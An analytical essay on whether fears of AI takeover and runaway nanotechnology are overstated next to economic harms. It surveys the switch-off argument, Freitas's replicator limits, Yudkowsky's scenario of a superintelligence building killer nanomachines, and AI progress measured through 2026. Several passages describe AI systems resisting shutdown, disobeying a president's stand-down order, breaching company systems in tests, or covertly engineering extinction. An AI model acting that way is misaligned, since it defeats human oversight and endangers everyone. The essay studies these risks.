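# Are fears of superintelligent AI and runaway nanotechnology overstated compared with near-term economic harms?

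## The claim and where it came from

For decades, some scientists and engineers have warned that artificial intelligence or nanotechnology could escape human control and destroy humanity. Other writers think such disasters are remote and that the main threat from AI is economic. They expect machines to do more and more of the paid work, and the wealth those machines create may never reach the people who lose their jobs.

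The warning about AI concerns superintelligence, an AI system much more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. A chess program that beats every grandmaster doesn't qualify, because it can only play chess. People fear a takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control over human affairs against people's will. Loss of control is broader and covers any situation in which AI systems act outside anyone's direction and people cannot readily regain control. A rogue program that took engineers a month to track down would count, even if it never governed anything. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. A war that killed a billion people would not meet this definition if the survivors could rebuild.

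In the usual account, a machine could do such harm without hating people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. Once it runs out of raw material, it uses any atoms within reach, including those in human bodies. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky added that a brain running a million times faster than a human one would do a year of thinking every 31 seconds, so people might have no time to react. Michael Shermer, the publisher of Skeptic magazine, retold both arguments in *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet*, a March 2017 column in Scientific American, before explaining why neither persuaded him.

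Nanotechnology is engineering at the scale of individual atoms and molecules. Much of it is routine, such as making coatings and parts of computer chips, and is not part of this dispute. The fear concerns molecular manufacturing, a proposed way to build products using machines that place molecules one by one. If such machines could also build copies of themselves, a badly designed one might keep copying itself. In 1986 the engineer K. Eric Drexler named the extreme case grey goo, in which self-copying nanomachines consume living matter without limit.

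### Bill Joy's joint warning

Bill Joy raised both fears in one essay, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us," which Wired published in April 2000. Joy was cofounder and chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems and had helped create the Java programming language, so readers could hardly dismiss him as an enemy of technology. He grouped genetics, nanotechnology and robotics under the initials GNR. In *Promise and Peril*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2000) described the order in which Joy expected trouble: first pathogens that a college laboratory could design, then self-copying nanomachines that would spread like a cancer, and finally robots that would match and then exceed human intelligence.

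All three technologies could produce things that copy themselves. Nuclear weapons require scarce materials and a costly programme, which has mostly kept them in the hands of governments. A pathogen or self-copying machine, however, can multiply on its own after a single release. Joy concluded that researchers should give up whole fields of work, which he called relinquishment.

Kurzweil had helped bring the dangers to Joy's attention and thought they were real, but he considered the remedy hopeless because banning a broad field would drive the work underground and leave it to the least scrupulous. He preferred narrow bans. One would cover machines able to copy themselves in the natural environment. Another would forbid machines to carry their own copying instructions. Under a design by the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle, they would have to fetch those instructions from a secure central server,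 and shutting it down would stop the copying. As evidence that society can cope with things that copy themselves, Kurzweil offered the computer virus. He estimated that the damage from viruses was much less than 0.1 per cent of the benefit people get from computers and networks. The precedent is weak because viruses rarely kill anyone, as he conceded, and he could only predict that a deadlier threat would provoke a far stronger response.

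Brown and Duguid (2000), two researchers at Xerox, raised a different objection in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, arguing that Joy had overlooked the role of people. Futurists of the 1950s had expected a small nuclear power plant in every home, but protesters, worried neighbours, regulators and treaties drastically slowed the whole industry. They wrote that forecasters tend to count "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", as if every step after the first were trivial. Nobody had laid out a route from simulated nanotechnology devices to working ones.

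Brown and Duguid also judged computer science to be about as far as it ever was from a machine with the learning abilities or linguistic competence of a five-year-old. Chatbots have since proved them wrong about language. That mistake doesn't undermine their argument about social controls, but the argument depends on the controls arriving in time. Their examples, nuclear plants and genetically modified crops, are technologies that spread slowly because plants take time to build and crops take time to grow.

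### The economic alternative

The cognitive scientist Bradley Love put the sceptical reply in economic terms. He posted a first version, *Fear Humans, Not Artificial Intelligence*, on his website in May 2016. The Conversation published a later version after 19 October, when the physicist Stephen Hawking repeated his warnings about AI at the launch of a Cambridge research centre.

Love suspected that technology leaders enjoyed the thought of ending or saving the world because it flattered them, and that researchers had noticed it brought in money. Even if he was right about their motives, that doesn't show whether the danger is real. His technical argument is stronger. He wrote that the program that had recently beaten a human expert at Go refined methods from the 1980s and owed its gains to more data and computing power. Such systems maximise whatever objective their makers set, and when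 they go wrong, incompetence is a more likely cause than malice.

Love doesn't examine his own example closely enough. In it, an AI guards the American nuclear arsenal during the Cold War. A reactor accident brings down the power grid, the AI infers a Soviet attack, and the president orders it in a shaky voice to stand down. The AI takes the shakiness as a sign of coercion and launches. Love argues that the fault would lie with the people who built it. But an AI that nobody would call superintelligent has still ended humanity, after the president tried to stop it.

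Love thinks the real dangers "tend to be economic and social in nature". He expects AI to create tremendous wealth and leave many people without jobs. He doubts that they will find new occupations the way displaced workers did after the Industrial Revolution, because machines "may be better at every possible job". He also worries that people will stop looking after one another once machines provide care.

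A machine better than people at every possible job would be very nearly a superintelligence. The largest economic loss and the takeover scenario therefore require much the same technology, and anyone who thinks that technology is far off ought to discount both. Smaller losses could come from software that does only part of an office job tolerably well. Love ends by naming climate change and weapons of mass destruction as the proper worries for humanity's future, so even he does not simply replace the fear of extinction with the fear of unemployment.

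### The switch-off argument

Sceptics also doubt takeover because it involves so many steps. Shermer quotes the robotics engineer Alan Winfield, who listed five conditions: people build an AI equal to a human; it comes to understand fully how it works; it improves itself into a superintelligence; it starts, by accident or malice, to consume resources; and people fail to switch it off. The probability of all five is the product of each one's probability, given the earlier ones. If each is 50 per cent, the result is about 3 per cent, but if each is 90 per cent, it is about 59 per cent. The number of steps therefore proves little without estimates of their probabilities. The list also describes only one route, and Love's nuclear AI reaches catastrophe without the first three steps.

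Shermer also cites the psychologist Steven Pinker, who complains that takeover stories project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto machines. This fairly describes some films, but it doesn't apply to the paperclip maker scenario, which involves no desire to dominate anyone.

Winfield's last link is the switch-off argument that takeover is unlikely because people would notice a dangerous machine and turn it off. The idea dates from the start of the field, when Alan Turing spoke of turning off the power, but the version people quote comes from Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, who was answering Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk. Schmidt said that people would surely notice, and "don't you think humans would then go about turning these computers off?" Gizmodo printed a longer version, in which he pictured the AI moving itself from computer to computer while people raced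 to switch off the last one. "It's a movie," he said. The argument would fail if a machine gave no sign of danger until too late, or if people saw the danger but were unable or unwilling to act.

Schmidt had once offered the ability to unplug an AI system as a reason for calm, but he later treated it as a precaution that somebody still needed to take. Fortune (2024) reported that in December 2024 he warned that once a system can improve itself, "we need to seriously think about unplugging it", and that people must make sure it cannot resist. When his interviewer asked whether such a system might be able to resist, he replied, "We better have somebody with the hand on the plug," according to Futurism's *The technologists should not be the only ones making these decisions*.

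The dispute intensified in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on aligning AI with human intentions, publicly agreed and put the chance above 10 per cent within ten years. Researchers had left AI companies with such warnings before, but Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that this time current employees backed the warning, soon after AI models had broken into real companies' systems during testing.

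President Donald Trump disagreed. Asked on 10 September whether he had any concerns about extinction, he said he had none. Business Standard's *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction* (2026) reports that he was worried about losing the AI race to China. Four days later he told a technology conference by telephone that "the robots will not be taking over" (Basu, 2026, *I am the Hoax Buster*). He argued that AI could be switched off, saying people will "always have something to stop them. We'll have a little gear. Boom."

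That remark comes from Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, which counters that no such button exists. Companies can turn off individual servers, but a powerful system runs across many computers at once. This does not refute Trump outright, since a company that knows where all its servers are can shut down every one of them. But his argument then depends on how many machines are involved, who owns them and whether the owners agree to shut them down.

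### Four claims in one

The sceptical position bundles together four claims, and evidence for one may leave the others untouched.

1. Takeover and runaway nanotechnology are improbable in the near future.
2. People could switch off a dangerous machine, and they would.
3. Economic harm from AI is likelier than catastrophe, or has already begun.
4. Attention should therefore move from catastrophe to economic harm.

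Few people hold all four claims. Schmidt accepted the first and denied the third in March 2016, when he dismissed the threats of takeover and job losses alike, as Roberts (2016) reported in *Google's Schmidt Says Computers Not a Threat to Humans or Jobs*. Trump made the first two claims but cited China instead of economic harm. The computer scientist Cal Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, holds the first claim firmly, arguing that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence and that enlarging today's language models will not be enough. But the harm he expects soon is "cyber mayhem" from reckless experiments, and he does not mention unemployment. Reed Albergotti (2026), in *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself*, comes closer to the fourth claim, warning that people who blindly believe the talk of extinction will miss real risks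 such as economic or social destabilisation.

The second claim supports the first but isn't essential to it. If nobody builds a superintelligence for fifty years, a takeover soon is improbable whether or not the switch works. A working switch also wouldn't prevent unemployment, because a company that saves money by replacing its staff has good reason to leave the machine on. The "therefore" in the fourth claim depends on two unstated premises: that attention to one danger reduces attention to the other, and that there is a sensible way to compare a small chance of an enormous loss with a large chance of a smaller one.

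### Three ways to overstate a fear

The word "overstated" can mean different things. Someone may give a feared event too high a probability, such as 10 per cent when the right figure is 1 per cent. Someone may expect it too early, such as in the 2030s when it would come, if at all, in the 2080s. Or journalists, legislators and funders may give the fear more attention than its probability and severity warrant, when other problems also need attention.

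Hubinger's estimate includes both a probability and a date, and a critic can accept one and reject the other. Winfield's chain includes no dates, so it bears only on the probability. Andrew Ng, then at the Chinese technology company Baidu, compared fear of AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars before anyone has set foot there. He was arguing that the danger is too distant to deserve attention now, but this inference is weak because a danger thirty years away needs attention now if the precautions take thirty years to prepare.

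Whether a rebuttal works also depends on when the danger is expected and when the rebuttal was written. VandeHei and Allen stress that nobody was calling AI an imminent high-level threat. The fear is about what follows once AI can improve itself, though one of the Anthropic researchers, Samuel Marks, thought extinction possible within the next few years. Proof that today's models could not seize control of anything would therefore not refute that warning. In 2017, Shermer was confident partly because AI had developed more slowly than predicted, which left time to build in checks. VandeHei and Allen found that by September 2026 people inside the companies were saying AI kept improving faster than they had thought possible.

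The distraction argument, which holds that concern about future catastrophe draws attention and resources away from present harm, uses only the third sense. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at work, has made a complaint of this kind. He could be right even if Hubinger's 10 per cent is also right, provided that concern about catastrophe does reduce the attention given to present harm. If people who worry about extinction worry about jobs just as much as everyone else does, the complaint is much weaker, however exaggerated the 10 per cent may be.

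## What physical calculations say about runaway nanomachines

Physics limits how fast any machine can copy itself, regardless of who builds it or why, so a disaster caused by runaway nanomachines ("grey goo") is easier to check by calculation than an AI takeover. Calculations can show how much energy and material the disaster would need and how quickly it could spread, but not whether anyone will build the machines.

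### Drexler's assembler

In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler began with the ribosome, the part of a living cell that makes proteins. It reads instructions from a strand of RNA and joins molecules in the order given. Drexler took this as proof that molecular machines can follow a program, and he proposed a sturdier kind called an assembler. It would look like a box with a stubby robot arm a hundred atoms long. A device behind the box would read a tape of instructions while conveyors brought in groups of atoms. The arm would press each group into place, and a chemical reaction would bond it there.

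With a tape reader, some chemical processing and a simple computer, the system could build a copy of itself. Drexler estimated that the parts would contain under 150 million atoms, then allowed a billion to leave a margin for error. He assumed that the arm could place a million atoms a second, about the rate at which a fast enzyme processes molecules. Placing a billion atoms at that rate would take 1,000 seconds, or nearly 17 minutes, which is roughly how long a bacterium needs to divide.

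He then imagined one such machine floating in a bottle of chemicals. Ten hours contain 36 periods of 1,000 seconds. If only the first machine made copies, it would make 36 in that time. If every copy also makes copies, the population doubles each period and reaches 2<sup>36</sup>, or about 69 billion machines. If they consist of carbon, they weigh about 1.4 milligrams in total, less than a mosquito. Another 30 doublings, which take a little over eight hours, bring the total to more than a ton. Drexler wrote that the machines would outweigh the Earth before the end of the second day, "if the bottle of chemicals hadn't run dry long before".

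The example assumes that copying takes 1,000 seconds however many machines there are. Real machines would need atoms of the right kinds, energy to bond them, a way to shed waste heat and access to fresh supplies. Drexler noted in the same chapter that if assemblers built a solid layer a metre thick in a day, the heat from one square metre could cook hundreds of steaks.

Later in the book, he warned that tough artificial "bacteria" able to eat almost anything might spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". Robert Freitas, a research scientist at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, tested that warning in the spring of 2000, partly in response to Joy's essay.

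### How fast replicators could consume the biosphere

Freitas (2000) argues in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* that runaway nanomachines would mainly endanger the biosphere, because living things supply both carbon and fuel. Ordinary rock holds too little energy to power them. Its natural radioactivity supplies less than a millionth of a watt per cubic metre, while nanomachine designs need at least 100,000 watts per cubic metre. Freitas put the mass of the biosphere at about 5 × 10<sup>15</sup> kilograms.

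The smallest machine Freitas thought plausible has about 70 million atoms and copies itself in 100 seconds. If copying speed were the only limit, its descendants would consume the biosphere in about 7,600 seconds, or just over two hours. He then added the other limits one at a time.

Travel slows the spread surprisingly little. Machines drifting on the wind at 10 metres a second need about a month to cover the Earth from a single starting point, but only six hours from 10,000 evenly spaced points and 40 minutes from a million. An accident would probably start in one place, so spread within hours or minutes would require someone to distribute the machines first.

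Scarce materials might also slow nanomachines without stopping them. Published designs contain roughly 4 to 8 per cent sulphur by weight, while the human body contains about 0.2 per cent. A machine that fed on living tissue might therefore take 19 to 41 times longer to copy itself, but a designer could choose materials that contain less sulphur. Oxygen would not run short, since burning a mass of sugar equal to the whole biosphere would use only about 0.5 per cent of the oxygen in the air.

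Waste heat is much harder to design around. Freitas used an estimate from Drexler's later work that building with carbon releases about 100 megajoules per kilogram. Converting the whole biosphere would therefore release about 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> joules. A warmer planet radiates more heat into space, and on Freitas's simple model an Earth 4°C warmer would shed about 10<sup>16</sup> extra watts, equal to about 6 per cent of incoming sunlight. At that rate, the conversion would take 5 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds, or about 20 months. Machines that worked faster would heat the planet more. If they let the surface reach the boiling point of water, they could finish in about two weeks.

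By Freitas's own figures, 20 months seems too long. If living matter resembles wood, it holds about 19 megajoules per kilogram, so the whole biosphere could release only about 10<sup>23</sup> joules, a fifth of the heat in the calculation. The machines would have to get the rest of their energy from sunlight, which warms the ground whether or not a machine uses it first. Because they would add less heat, they could finish in about four months with the same 4°C of warming, which is still more than a thousand times longer than two hours.

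The limit also depends on how much energy the machines waste as heat. Drexler thought that nearly reversible chemistry might one day release only 0.1 megajoules per kilogram, in which case the heat limit would let the machines finish in roughly 20 minutes. Freitas knew of no design that could come close to that figure. Plants, after billions of years of evolution, use about 38 megajoules for each kilogram of carbon they fix.

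Heat would also make the machines detectable, so a population that worked more slowly would be harder to notice. If it stayed too cool for satellites to detect, people would have to find it by sampling soil and water. But it would then need many years to consume the world's living matter, and plants would grow back in the meantime. Freitas estimated that the machines would have to remove between 0.4 and 10 per cent of that matter each year just to outpace regrowth.

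Freitas's most worrying case is gray dust, his name for machines that could float in the air and are made almost entirely of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen. They would take their carbon from carbon dioxide and run on sunlight, so they would not need to eat plants. The smallest that could survive ultraviolet light long enough to multiply would be about half a micrometre across and would copy itself in about 46 minutes. Starting from one machine and ignoring the time needed to spread, they would block 1 per cent of sunlight after 1.85 days and nearly all of it after two days. Instruments that measure sunlight would detect the change at around 1 per cent, about three and a half hours before nearly all sunlight was blocked. Better dust monitors might detect the machines much sooner. Once the sky was dark, growth would slow because the machines would be shading one another.

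Freitas concluded that vigilant monitoring would catch every case he examined early enough for an effective defence. The physics supports his claim about detection better than his claim about defence. His remedy for gray dust is a planet-wide net of fibres a billionth of a metre thick, carried by defensive nanorobots and launched from a million sites. The net would take about 24 hours to sweep the atmosphere once, though he thought faster versions were possible. His argument therefore assumes that the defenders have already stockpiled nanotechnology as good as the attacker's. He and Ralph Merkle wrote in their 2004 book *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that such countermeasures are feasible but would take significant effort to develop and deploy. Nobody has made that effort, which is reasonable while the threat doesn't exist.

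### Whether the chemistry works

These calculations assume that someone can build an assembler. The chemist Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the carbon molecules called fullerenes, thought nobody could. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003), published in Chemical & Engineering News, contains four letters between Smalley and Drexler.

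Smalley first argued that a robot's fingers would be too fat to fit around individual atoms and too sticky to let them go. Drexler replied that his assemblers had no such fingers. They would bring reactive molecules together in the right position, and the atoms within each molecule would stay bonded to their neighbours, as in ordinary chemistry. Drexler was right about his own proposal, and Smalley moved to a better objection.

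Drexler had compared assemblers to enzymes and ribosomes, so Smalley asked whether they would work in water, as enzymes do. Enzymes do precise chemistry, but they can't make steel, copper or a crystal of silicon. Smalley argued that an assembler working in water would have the weaknesses of a living thing, while one working dry would need "a vast area of chemistry that has eluded us for centuries". Drexler answered that conveyors and positioning devices would do the job of the water. Holding two molecules at the right angle makes the wanted reaction more likely, and keeping other molecules away prevents most unwanted ones. He cited calculations in *Nanosystems*, his 1992 technical book, which suggest that well-chosen reactions could run about a million times a second and fail very rarely.

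Smalley accepted that pushing molecules together causes reactions, but he doubted that they would be the right ones and expected the reactions that work reliably this way to form "a very, very short list". The central question is whether there are enough dependable reactions, because Drexler needed a set large enough to build every part of a machine, including the parts that do the building. Argument alone can't settle this. Drexler had calculations but no working device. Smalley's doubts drew on a chemist's experience of how often reactions go wrong, which didn't prove that the set must be too small.

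Smalley's objection is also limited to dry machines made of diamond-like material, though critics of grey goo sometimes assume it covers more. Bacteria already copy themselves in water, so the objection would not apply to an artificial organism with wet chemistry.

Many participants in a workshop described in the Royal Society's *Nanotechnology offers benefits but risks must be assessed* (2003) thought that self-copying nanorobots were probably physically impossible. In their full report of July 2004, the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering concluded instead that such machines were too far in the future to concern regulators. That later judgement was about timing, which can change as research tools change.

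### Accident and intent

Drexler himself came to think that grey goo was a distraction. In "Safe Exponential Manufacturing", a 2004 paper in the journal Nanotechnology, he and Chris Phoenix argued that useful molecular manufacturing doesn't require anything that can live in the wild. A desktop factory could hold its molecular machines in fixed positions and receive purified chemicals, power and instructions from outside. It could also make the parts for another factory, so production could still grow very quickly. A replicator loose in a forest would have to find food, digest thousands of different substances, carry its own instructions and survive the weather. None of these abilities would help a manufacturer, so there is "no incentive for anyone to do the difficult engineering work", as Drexler summarised the paper in *You have been 'grey gooed'*.

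This is a good argument against an accidental runaway. A desktop factory that breaks down won't start eating leaves, because its designers never gave it that ability. Freitas had similarly judged in 2000 that machines able to consume the biosphere were highly unlikely to arise solely by accident. He made an exception for deliberate experiments in artificial life, and he wanted an immediate international moratorium on those that used non-biological hardware outside a computer.

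Phoenix and Drexler's economic argument addresses only accidents and is much weaker against someone who wants the destruction. Physics World's *The future of nanotechnology* (August 2004) described the fear as a plague made "by accident or malevolent design", and a terrorist or a government doesn't choose weapons by manufacturing cost alone. Drexler himself expected military competition, having told Smalley only months earlier that failing to develop molecular manufacturing would amount to "unilateral disarmament". A weapon that would also eat its owner's crops has little appeal to most governments, but that wouldn't deter a group that wants everyone dead.

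A deliberate attack could also stay far below the heat limit. Freitas calculated that about 40 grams of machines, drilling through tissue, could kill a person in one second. Enough machines to kill everyone on Earth would weigh about 340,000 tonnes. At 100 megajoules per kilogram, making them would release about as much energy as the Earth receives from the sun in a fifth of a second. Far less mass would be needed if the machines released a potent toxin instead. The figure of many months is for destroying the biosphere, and people could die long before that.

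### Nanomachines designed by a superintelligence

In the later version of the fear, a superintelligence replaces the human engineers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Freitas had thanked for comments on his paper, gave an example in "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" in 2022. A superintelligence emails DNA sequences to companies that make biological molecules to order, then pays or persuades somebody to mix the products. The resulting proteins form a crude first factory, which builds tougher, diamond-like machines. These multiply using sunlight and the same four elements as Freitas's gray dust, spread through the atmosphere, enter people's bloodstreams and kill everyone at about the same time.

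Yudkowsky presented this as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do, so there might be a better plan that no human has thought of. The steps follow the same order as Drexler's. In 1986 Drexler expected engineers to build the first robot arms out of protein. He still expected the work to begin with biomolecular "3D printers" operating in solution and to lead by stages to factories that work dry, according to conversation notes published by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (2015). But Drexler had told Smalley that the project would need a coordinated engineering effort in many stages, while Yudkowsky's scenario compresses those stages into something an AI could do unnoticed.

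The pseudonymous physicist titotal argued in a 2023 essay on "diamondoid bacteria" that research on building diamond-like structures by positioning atoms had made very little progress, and that even a brilliant designer would need extensive experiments. The equations that govern electrons are well known, but no computer can solve them exactly for a large molecule. Designers use approximations, and the errors show up in the laboratory. Experiments take time, equipment and people, any of which might reveal an AI's plan.

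Yudkowsky replies that experts have underestimated computation before. Critics once told him that even a superintelligence might fail to predict how proteins fold, but in 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the folded shapes of most proteins very accurately. Drexler was right about a related point in 1986, when he wrote that designing a protein to fold predictably should be easier than predicting how a natural one folds. The biochemist David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing new proteins by computer.

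However, AlphaFold is weak evidence that an AI could do without a laboratory, because DeepMind trained it on well over 100,000 protein structures that scientists had worked out by experiment over about half a century. No comparable collection exists for dry, diamond-like machines. AlphaFold makes the first, protein-based stage of Yudkowsky's scenario more believable than it was in 2004, but it adds little support for the later stages.

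Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put less weight on any particular method in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that people facing a superintelligence would be like a novice playing a strong chess program, who can be sure of losing without knowing which moves will beat him. They also point to living cells as proof that very small self-copying machines are possible. In the book's fictional account of an AI that escapes, an engineered virus causes the first major harm.

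The chess comparison is imperfect because a chess program knows every rule and can simulate millions of positions, whereas an AI designing a new machine has to find out how the material behaves. But the chemical objections to grey goo don't refute the book's general point about takeover. Even if Smalley was right about dry assemblers, a hostile superintelligence could still use viruses, computer attacks or human helpers.

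The AI version also makes dates harder to estimate. *My Critique Of Drexler*, written 27 years after *Engines of Creation*, guessed that the world had come 10 to 30 per cent of the way to full nanotechnology and had one to three centuries to go. That guess assumes steady progress. If AI did most of the research, the timetable for nanotechnology would depend largely on that for AI, and the two fears Joy listed separately would become one.

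### What laboratories can build

Researchers can already position single atoms. In 1989 scientists at IBM used the tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope to arrange 35 xenon atoms into the company's initials. Others have since used mechanical force alone to pull single silicon atoms out of a surface and put them back, and physicists place individual phosphorus atoms in silicon to make experimental parts for quantum computers. All this work needs a large instrument, a carefully prepared surface and usually a vacuum and extreme cold. It is far slower than the million operations a second in Drexler's design, and none of the structures made this way can build anything.

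The wet route, which builds with biological molecules, has gone further. In 2018 a group in Munich built a tiny arm out of folded DNA and swung it with electric fields. Protein designers now produce molecules that bind to chosen targets or assemble themselves into cages and rings. In September 2025 researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported using an AI model to generate whole genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They tested about 300 designs, and 16 produced working viruses.

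That experiment supports both sides of the argument about AI. A model designed complete genomes that worked, which would have sounded fanciful a few years earlier. But around 95 per cent of its designs failed, the researchers had to make and test them to learn which ones, and the model had learned from natural genomes. The viruses can multiply only by taking over a living bacterium, which supplies the ribosomes, energy and raw materials. In late 2026 the general-purpose assembler is still hypothetical, and so is any free-living replicator that isn't modified life.

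### Mirror-image bacteria

Biologists now worry about mirror-image bacteria, a self-copying hazard that would not require Drexler's dry chemistry. Many biological molecules come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Life on Earth builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars, and a mirror-image bacterium would reverse both. It could in principle live and divide like an ordinary one, but its molecules would be the wrong shape for much of the machinery that other organisms use to recognise and destroy bacteria.

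In December 2024, Kate Adamala and 37 other scientists warned in the Science paper "Confronting Risks of Mirror Life" that a mirror bacterium might evade many of the immune defences of people, animals and plants. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria probably couldn't infect it. The scientists recommended that nobody create one without compelling evidence that it would be safe. Several of them, including Adamala, had previously hoped to make mirror cells themselves, so the warning is hard to dismiss as hostility to the field.

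The main reason to doubt the danger from a mirror organism is that it might starve or grow too slowly to matter, because most nutrients in nature have the wrong handedness for it. One response is that some nutrients, such as glycerol, have no handedness, and that a mirror version of a photosynthetic bacterium could live mostly on light, carbon dioxide and minerals. Nobody can test how well a mirror organism would compete in the wild without making one.

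Chemists have made mirror-image proteins, including a large enzyme that copies mirror DNA into mirror RNA, but nobody has made a working mirror ribosome or built any living cell entirely from non-living parts. Researchers writing in 2024 thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away. It would be dangerous because it could cause infections, so it could do harm without consuming the biosphere or producing enough heat for a satellite to detect. The fastest-growing ordinary bacteria divide every 15 to 20 minutes when food is plentiful, about as often as Drexler's imaginary machine in the bottle copies itself.

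## What measured progress says about how near superintelligence is

Researchers can test AI systems, whereas the dispute over nanomachines depends on calculation because nobody has built an assembler. By late 2026 they had measured how well AI could do mathematics, research and manual work, and how quickly it was improving. These tests don't show how far away superintelligence is, because nobody has a list of the abilities still missing. But researchers can check many of the specific reasons sceptics have given for thinking it is far off.

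### The sceptics' reasons

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the most developed case for gradual change in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They call AI "normal" because they think it resembles electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform society. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products with them and adopting those products, and they argue that each stage can only go so fast. Before a hospital can rely on a new model for diagnoses, somebody has to turn the model into a product, show that it is safe and reorganise the work around it.

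Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that intelligence differs from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. People's brains are much the same as they were ten thousand years ago, but people can do far more now because they have better tools, more knowledge and larger organisations. A cleverer machine gains power only if it gets access to money, equipment or other systems, and people can withhold that access. People can also use AI to increase their own power, so an AI should be compared with people who have AI. Narayanan and Kapoor expect controlling AI to become a growing part of human work.

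This is a weaker argument against catastrophe than it may seem. Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they consider the median outcome and give no probabilities, so someone could accept their forecast and still put the chance of a takeover at 10 per cent. They also call the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent, partly because intelligence has no single scale. But a system could beat the best humans at one kind of intellectual work after another even if no one agreed on a scale.

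Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at Georgia Tech, goes further and calls AGI an illusion in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), an article in the Journal of Cyber Policy. The Internet Governance Project's *Did AGI write this paper* (2024) summarises an earlier version. Mueller rejects the idea that a machine could have general intelligence like a person's, the habit of giving machines human motives such as self-preservation, and the assumption that superior calculation brings overwhelming power. Tests of ability can show what a machine can do and what equipment it can operate, but they can't settle what motives it would have.

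Newport thinks superintelligence, if it is possible, is "many, many key technical innovations away". AI companies reply that their models will find those innovations by designing better successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. Newport dismisses this as a trope that futurists have repeated since the 1960s and says it lets people avoid the technical details. He doesn't say which innovations are missing, so researchers can't track progress toward them, but they can measure how much AI research an AI can do.

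### Mathematics

In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each. The proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds even when the outside force on the fluid is smooth. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. Two months later a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. According to the Chinese technology site Huxiu, in *留给人类的时间不多了* ("Humanity doesn't have much time left", 2026), the proof takes up about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

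These results seriously weaken the idea that language models can only rearrange what people already know. They also show that running many copies of an agent can speed up research. Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours put in 880,000 agent-hours, about as many hours as 440 people work in a year. An agent's hour isn't equivalent to a mathematician's, but no university could assemble 10,000 mathematicians and get an answer within a week.

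Mathematics suits AI unusually well, though, because a computer can check proofs. A system can make thousands of bad attempts and keep the one that works. Most plans for acquiring power can't be checked this way, and a failed attempt might alert people. The proofs also provide little evidence about autonomy, since people chose the problems and, for the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematician worked alongside the model. In the International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) called AI's abilities "jagged" because leading systems answered expert-level questions in mathematics yet struggled to count the objects in a picture. Such gaps matter as much as AI's strengths in judging how near superintelligence is, though some may have closed since the report came out in February.

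### How much AI research AI can do

The speed limits that Narayanan and Kapoor describe are weakest inside the AI companies. Before February 2025, Claude wrote only a few per cent of the code that Anthropic added to its software. By May 2026, it wrote more than 80 per cent, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

The rest of the economy seems to be changing more slowly. Bengio and colleagues found that AI had at least 700 million weekly users by February 2026 and had spread faster than the personal computer, but asking a chatbot questions changes a business much less than rebuilding it around AI. The research group Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported that the best two scored 65 per cent on average, and that AI's economic impact seemed to be growing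 more slowly than its test scores. This slow adoption is good evidence against sudden mass unemployment but much weaker evidence against an AI takeover, because a dangerous system would only have to exist in one laboratory.

In September 2026 Anthropic estimated in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February (reported in Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) had divided AI research into more than sixty tasks and proposed a scale from 0 to 5 for how far AI automates each one. "Led" refers to level 4, at which the AI does most of a task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. The AI works with little or no human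 involvement only at level 5.

The 26 per cent refers to supervised work. Anthropic's own models rated the work, on a scale that Epoch AI admits is "quite subjective". The growth is more impressive than the level, provided the same method produced both figures. AI's share of the work also doesn't translate directly into speed. If AI did 26 per cent of a project instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the project would finish about 1.35 times as fast. Research would go much faster than that only if AI also sped up the work that people still lead.

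In one recurring test described in Anthropic's June account, the company gives a model code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run faster. By April 2026 the best model had achieved a 52-fold speed-up, while a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold one. However, Anthropic sets the goal and the measure of success in advance, and it says Claude is still much worse at choosing goals, which remains human work.

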